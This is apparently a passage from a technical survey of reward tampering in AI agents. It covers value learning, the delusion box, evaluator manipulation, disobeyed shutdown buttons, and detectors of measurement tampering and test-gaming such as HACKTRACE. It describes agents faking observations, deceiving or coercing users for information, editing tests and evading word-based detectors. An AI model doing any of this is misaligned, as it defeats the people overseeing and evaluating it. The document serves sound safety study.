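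A language model trained on graded answers is further from these designs, because it does not normally run the grading function on possible answers before it writes one. If developers train a separate reward model on human choices, an agent could query that model. Even so, the three claims are about an agent that maximises the objective its designers chose. Everitt and colleagues set aside the case in which a trained network develops a different goal, so the claims cannot show that a model trained on this objective would adopt it.

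Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, brought the idea into standard deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn from stored experience. Their method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's goals. If the reward differs noticeably from what the agent's learned reward model predicted, the method runs a check:

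1. It copies the agent and trains one copy with the new experience and another without it, for the same number of steps.
2. It predicts how each copy would behave, and scores both with the reward model and value estimates that the agent has now.
3. It stores the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

One of the seven test tasks was a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. With the check, a copy of the agent that learned from a +10 reward went on to push rocks. The current reward model still scored rocks as bad, so the agent discarded the experience. On all seven tasks, an agent using the method performed about as well as one trained on the intended reward.

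The forecast in the first step is essential. When the researchers instead compared the agent before and after a single training step, the check did not reliably prevent hacking. The agent's behaviour changed only after its value estimates had begun to favour the hack, and by then it was using those same estimates to judge the change.

They also tested a simpler approach, in which the agent kept learning but took all its rewards from a reward model frozen after early training. This agent performed as well as the one trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. In another task, where the frozen model contained errors, true performance collapsed. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent found behaviour that the frozen model scored far higher than any behaviour could truly earn. An agent has no reason to alter a fixed evaluator, but it can still exploit the evaluator's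 errors.

The full method depends on the initial evaluator too. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if each score is within ε of the truth, accepting an experience lowers true performance by at most 2ε, since each of the two scores can be wrong by ε. To get a good evaluator, they first trained the agent on data without hacking, which for the grid tasks came from versions with the switch or other loophole removed. On one task, 300 steps of this training were enough, but without any, the method did no better than the ordinary learner. The checks also made training on the simulated robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Except in one additional test, they scored the copies using the environment's true dynamics, which a real-world agent would have to learn.

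Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. Suppose an agent has learned from the wrong settings on the grid that rocks are worth +1 and diamonds −1. The user then starts to reward diamonds. A copy that learned from this correction would gather the diamond, but the current reward model would give that behavior a low score, so the check would discard the correction as a suspected hack.

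## Can an AI learn what people value without steering the lesson?

An agent that judges every future by today's evaluation can mistake a correction for a hack. Designers could instead build an agent that, like Dewey's value learner, treats human judgements as evidence about a standard it cannot observe. This agent expects to learn more about its goal, so it can plan for corrections and even look for them. But its actions also affect what evidence it gets, and some evidence would leave it with an easier goal.

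*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The banker goal is easy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor goal gives 1. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child wants as much reward as possible under whichever goal the answer selects, the child will ask the mother.

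The value learner's formula weights each reward function R by its probability P(R | h) after the complete history h. It gives asking the mother a value of 10 and asking the father a value of 1. Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have earned 10 instead of 9 under the banker goal, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor goal. The child accepts a sure loss under both goals in order to end up with the easier one.

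### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function it expects to learn on average. In other words,

Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. A process is uninfluenceable if background facts about the environment fix how probable each reward function is, so that the agent can only discover those facts. If μ stands for a possible environment, this means that

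P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The same child, with the same habit of trusting the first answer, can fall into any of three classes depending on what it believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Learning process |
| --- | --- |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
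| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |

When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child expects the same mixture of goals whichever parent it asks. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain of the banker goal if it asked the mother, and of the doctor goal if it asked the father, so both goals would have to be right. No background fact can make both right, so the child's choice of parent determines which goal it learns.

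Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, unlike the child, an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under all its candidate goals. But it can still manipulate what it learns. In their chess example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal without changing the side it will play. Whether or not it does so, "white wins" and "black wins" each have a probability of 1/2 of becoming the goal, so the process is unriggable. Since losing on purpose is much easier than winning, the agent reverses its goal and throws the game.

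Uninfluenceable learning rules out this trick, but it does not guarantee a sensible goal. Given a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same behaviour. For the child who finds all four combinations equally likely, one such counterpart has a strange goal when both parents would say "banker", namely one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. So designers still have to choose which background facts define the goal.

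### Learning the standard directly

One option is to make the person's own standard the goal and treat everything the person does as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known form, CIRL. In CIRL, a human and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are their actions. Only the human knows θ, which encodes the human's preferences. The robot starts with probabilities for θ and updates them as it watches the human act. It can learn that a person wants coffee without taking on the goal of getting coffee for itself, because its goal is always to serve the person.

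The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, and the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the human considered only the first round, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that takes this to mean θ is near 0.5 makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the first round's reward by 0.02 but raises the second's by 4.1.

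Such a robot can't plan to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. Let d be the evidence that an action a might produce. Then, for any action,

Σ_d P(d | a) · P(θ | d, a) = P(θ),

so the belief that the robot expects to have on average is the belief it has now. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils. It asks its supervisor a suggestive question, to which almost anyone would answer "paperclips". Say the robot starts with even odds. An honest question that people answer correctly 90% of the time would move its belief in paperclips to 90% or 10%, which averages 50%. If people answer the suggestive question with "paperclips" 99% of the time whatever they want, the belief stays at 50% and the question achieves nothing.

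The protection depends on the robot using the same beliefs to plan and to interpret answers. Developers often find a separate reward predictor more convenient, but a simple one might take every answer of "paperclips" at face value. A robot that knows this can gain by asking the suggestive question. Everitt and Hutter suggest allowing only policies under which the predictor's expected future belief equals its current belief. They warn that sometimes no policy may meet this condition, for example when the robot can foresee exactly what the predictor will learn.

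In Claim 4, Everitt and colleagues state that the only instrumental goal a direct learner may have for the data people provide is to make those data more informative about the intended reward function. They assume that the data are private and uninformative, in the same sense as the reward function in Claim 2, and do not enter into the reward itself. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user's correction is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond. The TI-ignoring agent met the user only because the user stood on its route. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of corrections, the direct learner would not update on it.

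### Learning what people would have said

A second design defines the goal by events the agent cannot affect. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own message. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

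The designers pick a fixed safe policy, and the agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted had it followed that policy. According to Claim 5 of Everitt and colleagues, which relies on the same three assumptions as their Claim 2, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. On the grid, suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections predicts that the settings would then have favoured diamonds, so it gathers the diamond without needing to visit the user first.

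Armstrong and colleagues compared this design with a standard learner on a small grid based on the career example. Money lay one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step cost 0.1. An agent that asked nobody gave each career a probability of 1/2. The safe policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent pursued whichever career she would name. The researchers also used her answer to measure true reward.

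| What the agent believes | What the standard learner does | Reward it credits itself with | Its true reward | True reward of the counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

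When both parents will say "doctor", the standard learner avoids asking because the answer would replace a 50% chance of the banker goal with certainty of the doctor goal. When it knows that the mother will say "banker", it still makes a pointless trip to hear her say it, because only an answer it has heard counts. The experiment shows these faults clearly, but the comparison favours the counterfactual agent by design, since the mother's answer defines both that agent's goal and the true reward. With real people, someone would have to argue that the safe policy leads the agent to learn the right values.

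The AI may also learn too little. Everitt and Hutter point out that it cannot ask for the information it needs, and can learn it only if the safe policy would have come across it. Suppose the safe policy for the apricot AI is to wait beside the observer, but the AI serves a mouldy apricot and the observer objects. The AI may ignore the objection, because the observer would never have seen the mould or mentioned it if the AI had waited.

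### When the evidence is wrong

An agent that does not want to corrupt its evidence can still believe evidence that is already corrupt. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) model this problem as a corrupt-reward decision process. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes C_s(r(s)), where the corruption function C_s may distort the reward differently in each state. In their example, a house robot steps into the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it read 1. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start.

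Without some limit on corruption, an agent cannot learn the true rewards. For every world with true rewards r(s), there is a mirror world with true rewards 1 − r(s) and a corruption function that makes all the observations identical. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether showering is worthless and baking cakes is good, or the reverse. Because an agent behaves the same way in both worlds, its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. It follows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent, a result known as a no-free-lunch theorem.

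An agent can still do badly when corruption is limited. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues also considers easy worlds, in which only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even an agent that maximises expected true reward, and treats what it observes purely as evidence, can have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With a hundred such states, the regret is 0.99. After visiting them all, the agent settles in the state whose observed reward seems best, but its observations cannot rule out that this state is corrupt.

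An agent that learns the reward of each state only while it is there may be unable to tell whether a reading is false. For example, an agent might visit two states, A and B, at most one of which gives false readings. If it reads 0 for A while in A, and 1 for B while in B, either reading could be false, so the true rewards of A and B could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent could instead learn about both states from each, and got the same two readings in both places, it could trust them, because a false reading that appeared in both places would mean that both states give false readings.

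More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn every true reward when it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With two corrupt states, observing from five states is enough because at least three of the observations will be correct. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time. Stories can meet this condition because people can tell them almost anywhere about almost anything. Careful human evaluations that the agent receives back in a laboratory can also meet it.

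This problem arises less easily in CIRL, because a person's action mostly tells the robot about states that are easy to reach. The 2017 paper describes a case where the robot always misreads the person's action in one state, seeing an attempt to stay when the person is trying to leave. The person's actions in that state succeed only half the time, so the outcomes fit both readings. If the robot considers a faulty sensor less likely than a person who wants to stay, it stays there permanently. This example is much more contrived than the shower example, so CIRL may be less vulnerable.

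When an agent cannot get feedback from several places, it can help to pick at random among the states with high observed reward. The agent will then probably avoid corrupt states if they are rare. In the easy worlds described above, this limits regret to about 0.06 per step if no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt.

All these results assume that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This is reasonable for a wet sensor but not for an observer who is mistaken about mould and will give the same wrong answer in every room.

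### Who supplies the model of human judgement?

A direct learner needs to know how judgements depend on values, such as how probable a button press is if the observer wants apricots or if they want plums. Everitt and colleagues object that the agent cannot learn these probabilities from its own data, because it never observes the person's true values. The designers must supply them, as with Dewey's value learner. One proposal is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose what serves their goals and err more often when the options are close in value. But evidence need not follow this pattern once the agent has tampered with it, so the model may misinterpret the cases that matter most.

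The counterfactual design partly avoids the objection. The agent only has to predict what reward function would have resulted in the hypothetical world, and it can learn this from experience if people respond to the agent the same way there as in the actual world. It does not need a theory of how their responses reflect their values.

Another reply is that researchers can build a good enough model of people from data. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did so in *AssistanceZero* for a version of the building game Minecraft with over 10^400 possible goals. Their assistant helps a player build a house without being shown the plan. It cut a simulated player's building actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%. It also reduced the work of real players and learned from corrections. After it built some walls too high, a player broke one block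 of the extra layer, and the assistant removed the rest.

This is good evidence that direct learning can work beyond toy problems. However, Laidlaw and colleagues had a dataset of finished houses, so they knew the correct goal during training and could calculate the true reward, whereas nobody has a comparable dataset of people's values.

### Corrections that the agent explains away

A wrong model can make an agent dismiss a genuine correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ represents the person's preferences. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips the sign and the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then looks better for either value of θ, so no advice about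 θ can change the AI's choice.

The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even if every other case gave the maximum of 2, the total would be −0.6. A shutdown button does not help if the AI decides whether to obey, because it treats the order as more information about θ and still expects to gain by carrying on. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the AI disobeys, which yields an expected 0.9. But a faulty AI avoids the states in which the button works if it can, and then the expected value is negative again.

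Earlier theorems showed that agents uncertain about their goals have reason to accept shutdown, but they do not cover this case because they assume that the agent has the correct beliefs about θ. *Human Control* (2023) lists sufficient conditions for a CIRL agent to obey. Among other things, the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown and the agent must know what the person has observed, but few people could guarantee either in an emergency.

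Some disobedience is desirable, however. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that, when people make mistakes, an agent that understands their preferences can serve them better by departing from their literal orders. But an agent with a bad model of those preferences also departs from orders, for a reason that looks just as good by its own calculation.

Everitt and colleagues propose combining designs so that the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if its current learning process will never change. It therefore has no motive to stop people from changing that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that outputs a reward function of the user's choice. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The combined design addresses this by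 making the agent ignore such modifications when it plans. As with the TI-ignoring agent, this also means that the agent will not defend the process against a stranger.

### Getting answers by force or deceit

Claim 4 allows the agent to want more information, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it might interrogate the user by force. A direct learner takes the harm into account, since it scores the interrogation by every standard it considers possible. Suppose an observer wants either apricots or plums, with even odds, and refuses to say which. The AI serves one fruit a day for 100 days and scores 1 each time it serves the right one. It expects to score 50 by guessing and 100 if it knows the answer, so forcing an answer gains it 50. The AI leaves the observer alone if the interrogation is a loss of 200 under every candidate standard, but forces an answer if the loss is only 10 or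 the designers forgot to include it.

An assistant may find it easier to learn a person's values by deceiving them than by using force. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who picks one of two computers for a job. The person cares a great deal whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly who made the chips. If both computers are of the ordinary kind, the choice reveals nothing about the stronger preference. An assistant that will later schedule jobs for this person can therefore make one computer appear to be a graphics machine and see which one the person picks. The assistant shares the person's goal exactly and deceives them in order to serve it.

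Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer needs to interfere if it and the human can message each other freely. They add that in practice messaging takes people time and effort, and that an assistant with many decisions to make could not ask about every one.

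## What if the AI falsifies what the evaluator sees?

An AI can get a false verdict by taping a photograph of an apricot over the camera lens, without changing the observer, the button or the standard for apricots. The observer still applies the right standard correctly, but to a misleading picture. If the photograph and a real apricot look identical on the screen, the observer can't distinguish them by any standard that uses only the picture.

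Judging the future by today's evaluation does not help, because today's evaluation would also approve of the photograph. Claim 6 of Everitt and colleagues is that a standard reinforcement learner may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the input to its reward function. The agent can run today's reward function on any input, because the function is a program. To judge the future by today's camera as well, the agent would need a description of that future world, including what lies on the plate, to work out what an uncovered camera would show.

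### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked which agents would falsify their own observations if this were easy. They imagined a delusion box, a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box, which can turn its input into any observation the agent chooses. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agents are idealised planners that consider every environment a computer program could describe, and they differ mainly in what gives them utility.

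| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learner | A high reward in its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

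Suppose the reinforcement learner believes with probability p that a working box exists, and expects an average reward of r per step if the box exists but stays unused. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, using the box is worth at least p per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most p · r + (1 − p). The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 71% if r is 0.6. The goal seeker may need far less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If achieving the goal takes four steps and faking the evidence takes one, a probability above 1/8 is enough for it to choose faking.

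The knowledge seeker gains most from observations it did not expect. It can't learn anything about the world behind the box from a program it wrote itself. Once the agent knows its world contains a delusion box, made-up observations can't rule out any more of the possible worlds that contain one, but real observations can. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version of the agent that already knows how its environment responds, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They give arguments for these results, not full proofs.

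The knowledge seeker wouldn't make a good servant, though. It wants to find out what is on the plate but doesn't care what it finds. It is immune to the box because it wants information for its own sake, and an agent that wants apricots lacks that immunity.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can give itself full reward for as long as its code survives, so only its survival still affects its reward. Under some simplifying conditions, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. They add that the self-rewriting Gödel Machine design would not prevent an agent from using the box.

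### Diamonds taped to the lens

Everitt and colleagues built a small version of this problem on their grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent now sees only the four cells above it and to its right, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four cells it sees. Another tile adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

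The grid contains one real diamond, so an honest agent sees at most one in the goal area. An agent that first fills its view with four fakes and then goes to look at the goal area sees four. The reward function is unchanged and counts diamonds as its designers intended.

If the agent and the evaluator see through the same camera, the agent has some reason to keep the lens clean, because it needs the camera to find its way. If designers give the evaluator a separate camera, the agent no longer has this reason, because it can cover the evaluator's camera and still see.

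One remedy is to reward the whole history of actions and observations instead of only the latest observation, as Dewey's observation-utility maximizer can. The history includes the agent's visits to the special tile. According to Claim 7, if some fixed policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the problem. The proof uses a function that rewards the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. On the grid, this means rewarding it for moving one step up, one step right, and then standing still. But designers who know the right policy could program it directly, without a reward. A useful function would have to recognise success on routes that nobody planned, and faked observations make that hard. A history-based reward also offers no protection against an agent that replaces the reward function itself, so designers would need to combine it with one of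 the remedies for that problem.

### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Bill Hibbard replied to Ring and Orseau in his 2012 journal article *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then assigns utility to the state of the world in that model, so observations affect utility only as evidence about the world. An agent that has taped a photograph over the lens knows where the picture came from, so it does not believe there is an apricot on the plate, and its utility does not rise.

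Everitt and colleagues turn this idea into what they call belief-based rewards. A planning agent usually summarises its history in a belief state, such as a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, and they feed this belief state to the reward function. Suppose the list contains the probability that the apricot is real and the probability that it is fake, and the reward is the probability that it is real. The agent now has to make itself believe that the apricot is real, which is difficult without getting a real one.

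The weak point is the format in which the agent stores its belief. Further training might leave the agent with a model that stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, so that a 90% belief in a real apricot would be (0.1, 0.9) instead of (0.9, 0.1). The reward function would still treat the first number as the probability that the apricot is real, so the agent would get more reward by supplying fakes, although nothing outside the agent had changed.

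As with changes of reward function, the two designs respond differently to a change of model. A TI-considering agent foresees that a new model would lead its later self to act differently. It may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its current model (Claim 8), and could resist training that would improve its predictions. It could also accept the new model and adjust the reward function to match. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will always use its current model. It has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9), as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

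Claim 9 protects the model from tampering, but belief-based rewards produce apricots only if two further conditions hold. First, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent may get reward by entering belief states that the function misreads. Second, the beliefs have to represent what matters for the task. Training a model only to predict observations encourages it to represent what lies behind a photograph only when that could affect a later observation. On the grid it could, because the fakes can come off. If no later observation could expose a fake, this training would not encourage the model to distinguish it from the real thing.

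### Finding the human's concept in the AI's model

A list of two numbers with known meanings is easy to read, but a model that an AI learns for itself has no labels. Hibbard accepted that designers would have to specify in advance what the utility function is about and then match that specification to structures in the learned model.

John Wentworth describes the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. These things are latent variables in their models of the world, variables they never observe directly. People also care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone who wants a missing friend to be living happily wants this to be true, even if they will never hear any news. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything,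 in the world or in another model corresponds to a latent variable in a person's model.

Suppose the apricot observer wants a fresh apricot. In the observer's model, freshness is a single property, since recently picked fruit is firm and fragrant and old fruit is not. The AI's model has separate variables for picking date, firmness and scent, and it includes a storage method that keeps a month-old apricot firm and fragrant. No single variable in this model is freshness. Defining freshness by picking date or by firmness would fit every apricot the observer has ever praised, but the stored apricot is fresh only by the second definition.

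The AI could avoid the question by planning with the observer's model, in which freshness is well defined. But that model makes false predictions about stored fruit, so the AI would plan badly with it. If the AI uses its own better model, freshness may have no definite meaning. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An accurate model contains no ghosts, so there is nothing for the AI to make happy.

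Wentworth does not think all concepts are like this. "Tree" refers to a pattern found all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. "Apricot" is probably as safe. Modern language models also know a lot about how people use the word "fresh", which makes a good match more likely than it would be for an AI that knew only chemistry. But designers still have to find that knowledge inside the model, make the goal refer to it, and keep the reference correct as training changes the model.

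### Detecting false measurements

Designers might be able to tell when their evidence is false even without finding every human concept. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing this. In its setup, overseers take several measurements of an outcome, and an AI may manipulate all of them to create the illusion of success.

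Roger and colleagues' best-controlled dataset turns the SmartVault, an example from work on eliciting latent knowledge, into short Python programs. A vault starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber then run commands that change the vault, and three measurements check its greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, while other commands have made the vault report a diamond's shine and description regardless of what it contains. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, because all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone.

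The detector trains on a trusted set of 5,000 programs, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set of 20,000. In the untrusted set, 10% of programs are fake positives and 40% are real positives, so a fifth of the programs that pass every check have no diamond. The training data includes the measurements for both sets but doesn't label which untrusted positives are fake. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

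Most of the methods use a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. The model has already learned to predict the measurements, so its internal activity may represent tampering. One method trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, on the assumption that the disagreement comes from something like tampering that only partly worked. The hope is that the probe will also detect tampering that falsified every measurement. Another method trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the assumption that fake positives differ more from the trusted ones than real positives do.

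On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. On a second dataset of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors instead of making a profit, the probe trained on inconsistent measurements did best but was far from perfect. A classifier trained on the true labels was nearly perfect on the same stories, so the difficulty was in identifying the right feature. On a dataset of computer functions that pass their tests but may be wrong, none of the methods closed much of the gap. Roger and colleagues consider it unrealistic that this dataset contains no botched tampering that leaves strong evidence. In all four datasets, the researchers created the mismatches themselves and did not train an AI to tamper.

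In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) returned to this benchmark with a method that needs no measurements from the untrusted set. They train several classifiers that all fit the trusted examples, then train the classifiers to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier ends up tracking the diamond and another the measurements. The method performed competitively with earlier ones.

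The method has two drawbacks. First, somebody has to guess how often the two concepts give different labels in the new data. On other datasets, a version that assumed they differ at least half the time did poorly when the true rate was lower. Second, somebody has to pick the right classifier. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few correct labels from the new data, but overseers who cannot recognise tampering may be unable to supply them.

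### Tampering of a new kind

Detection works only partly on kinds of tampering that are new to the detector. The most direct test is in *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected 173,561 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. The prompts invited shortcuts, such as emptying a test file or writing the expected outputs into the solution. The detector combines the model's internal activity as it writes with simple features of the finished files. The paper scores the detector by the probability that it ranks a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem.

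| What was new to the detector | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Only the programming problem | 0.997 |
| A kind of shortcut within the solution | 0.99 |
| A kind of tampering with the tests | 0.76–0.82 |
| The coding environment | 0.917 or 0.634, depending on the version |

New kinds of test tampering were much harder to detect than new shortcuts within the solution. They also matter more here, because changing the tests falsifies the evidence, which a bad solution does not do. A score of 0.8 means the detector puts one pair in five in the wrong order. The version in the last row scored only 0.634, even though it had looked best on the original data. These conditions were also favourable, because another language model could read the finished files and label each shortcut, whereas Roger and colleagues were concerned with tampering that nobody can label.

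Labelling only the tampering that worked can make a detector less reliable. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on problems where the model could edit the tests. Those trained only on successful exploits scored between 0.13 and 0.65 when tested on all attempts, so some of them usually rated a shortcut as less suspicious than honest work. Detectors trained on all attempts scored at least 0.96.

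A detector that learns only from normal activity needs no examples of tampering, so it might cope better with new kinds. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors. They trained two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names and by a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors learned from correct answers to easy questions, then had to flag use of the faulty rule on hard ones. One of the better detectors, which could also study the unlabelled test questions, scored an average of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Many scores for Llama on subjects other than arithmetic were close to chance, and no detector worked for every model and task. The researchers had taught these models a simple rule, so we can probably learn little from the results about an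 AI that works out its own way to deceive a camera.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works when training penalises what it flags. Jiang and colleagues had more success penalising what their own detector flagged. In runs of 120 steps with a prompt that permitted cheating, strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. When they instead penalised what a detector based on word frequencies flagged, the model learned to write its shortcuts mostly without comments, and that detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Their own detector, which played no part in that training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts, which is a reason to keep at least one detector out of the reward.

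## What if the AI can change the people who evaluate?

An AI can get an undeserved button press by persuading the observer to count a plum as an apricot, even if the lens is clean, the picture is accurate and the button works. Engineers can guard against a hacked scoring program by storing a copy and running that instead, but they can't store an unchanging copy of the observer to consult whenever the AI needs a judgement. The observer talks to the AI every day and may judge fruit differently next month as a result.

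In 2017 Abram Demski divided wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. As Demski restates it in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the easy problem is that a reinforcement learner has a motive to hack whatever supplies its reward. An observation-utility agent doesn't have this motive. The hard problem is that when the standard comes from a human, the AI can manipulate that person's feedback.

An observation-utility agent needs a standard that it can apply to any predicted future. It has only a rough model of a human observer's standard, built from past answers, and it needs more answers to improve the model. If it scores plans by its current guess at the observer's standard, it has no motive to manipulate anyone, but it also gains nothing by correcting a bad guess. If it scores plans by whatever standard it will attribute to the observer next week, it can correct the guess, but it can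 also use the week's conversations to steer the observer towards an easier standard.

Uninfluenceable learning avoids this dilemma if there is a fixed fact about the observer to discover. But suppose the AI gives the observer a real and lasting taste for plums, and the observer then asks for one. The request is sincere and accurate. A learner whose goal is defined by the observer's original taste would disregard the request, but somebody has to decide that the original taste counts rather than the new one.

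### Changing what the programmer wants

Yudkowsky gives an extreme version of this problem, in which designers try to build an AI that does what its programmer wants. They end up with an AI that assigns these utilities:

| What the programmer desires | What exists | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, weakly | 20 of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | 60 |

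The numbers fit a simple rule in which each wanted item is worth 1 if the desire for it is weak and 2 if it is strong. If the programmer wants something hard to get, the AI scores highest by making the programmer strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then producing a great deal of it to satisfy the new desire.

Yudkowsky argues that designers cannot patch this. If they cap the utility, or make the AI ignore how strongly the programmer wants things, the AI still gains by making the programmer want something it is nearly certain to obtain. For example, an AI might score 1 if the programmer's desire comes true and 0 otherwise. If it can supply X with probability 0.9 and iron with probability 0.999, changing the programmer's desire from X to iron raises its expected score by about 0.1.

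If the designers instead forbid the AI to modify the programmer, Yudkowsky argues, it can no longer talk to the programmer, because talking to people modifies them. Forbidding only changes in desire does not help much, since a programmer who learns that X is poisonous will stop wanting X. Carroll and colleagues studied a formal version of this rule, which allows an AI to act only in ways that leave the person's evaluations to develop as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the rule permitted only inaction.

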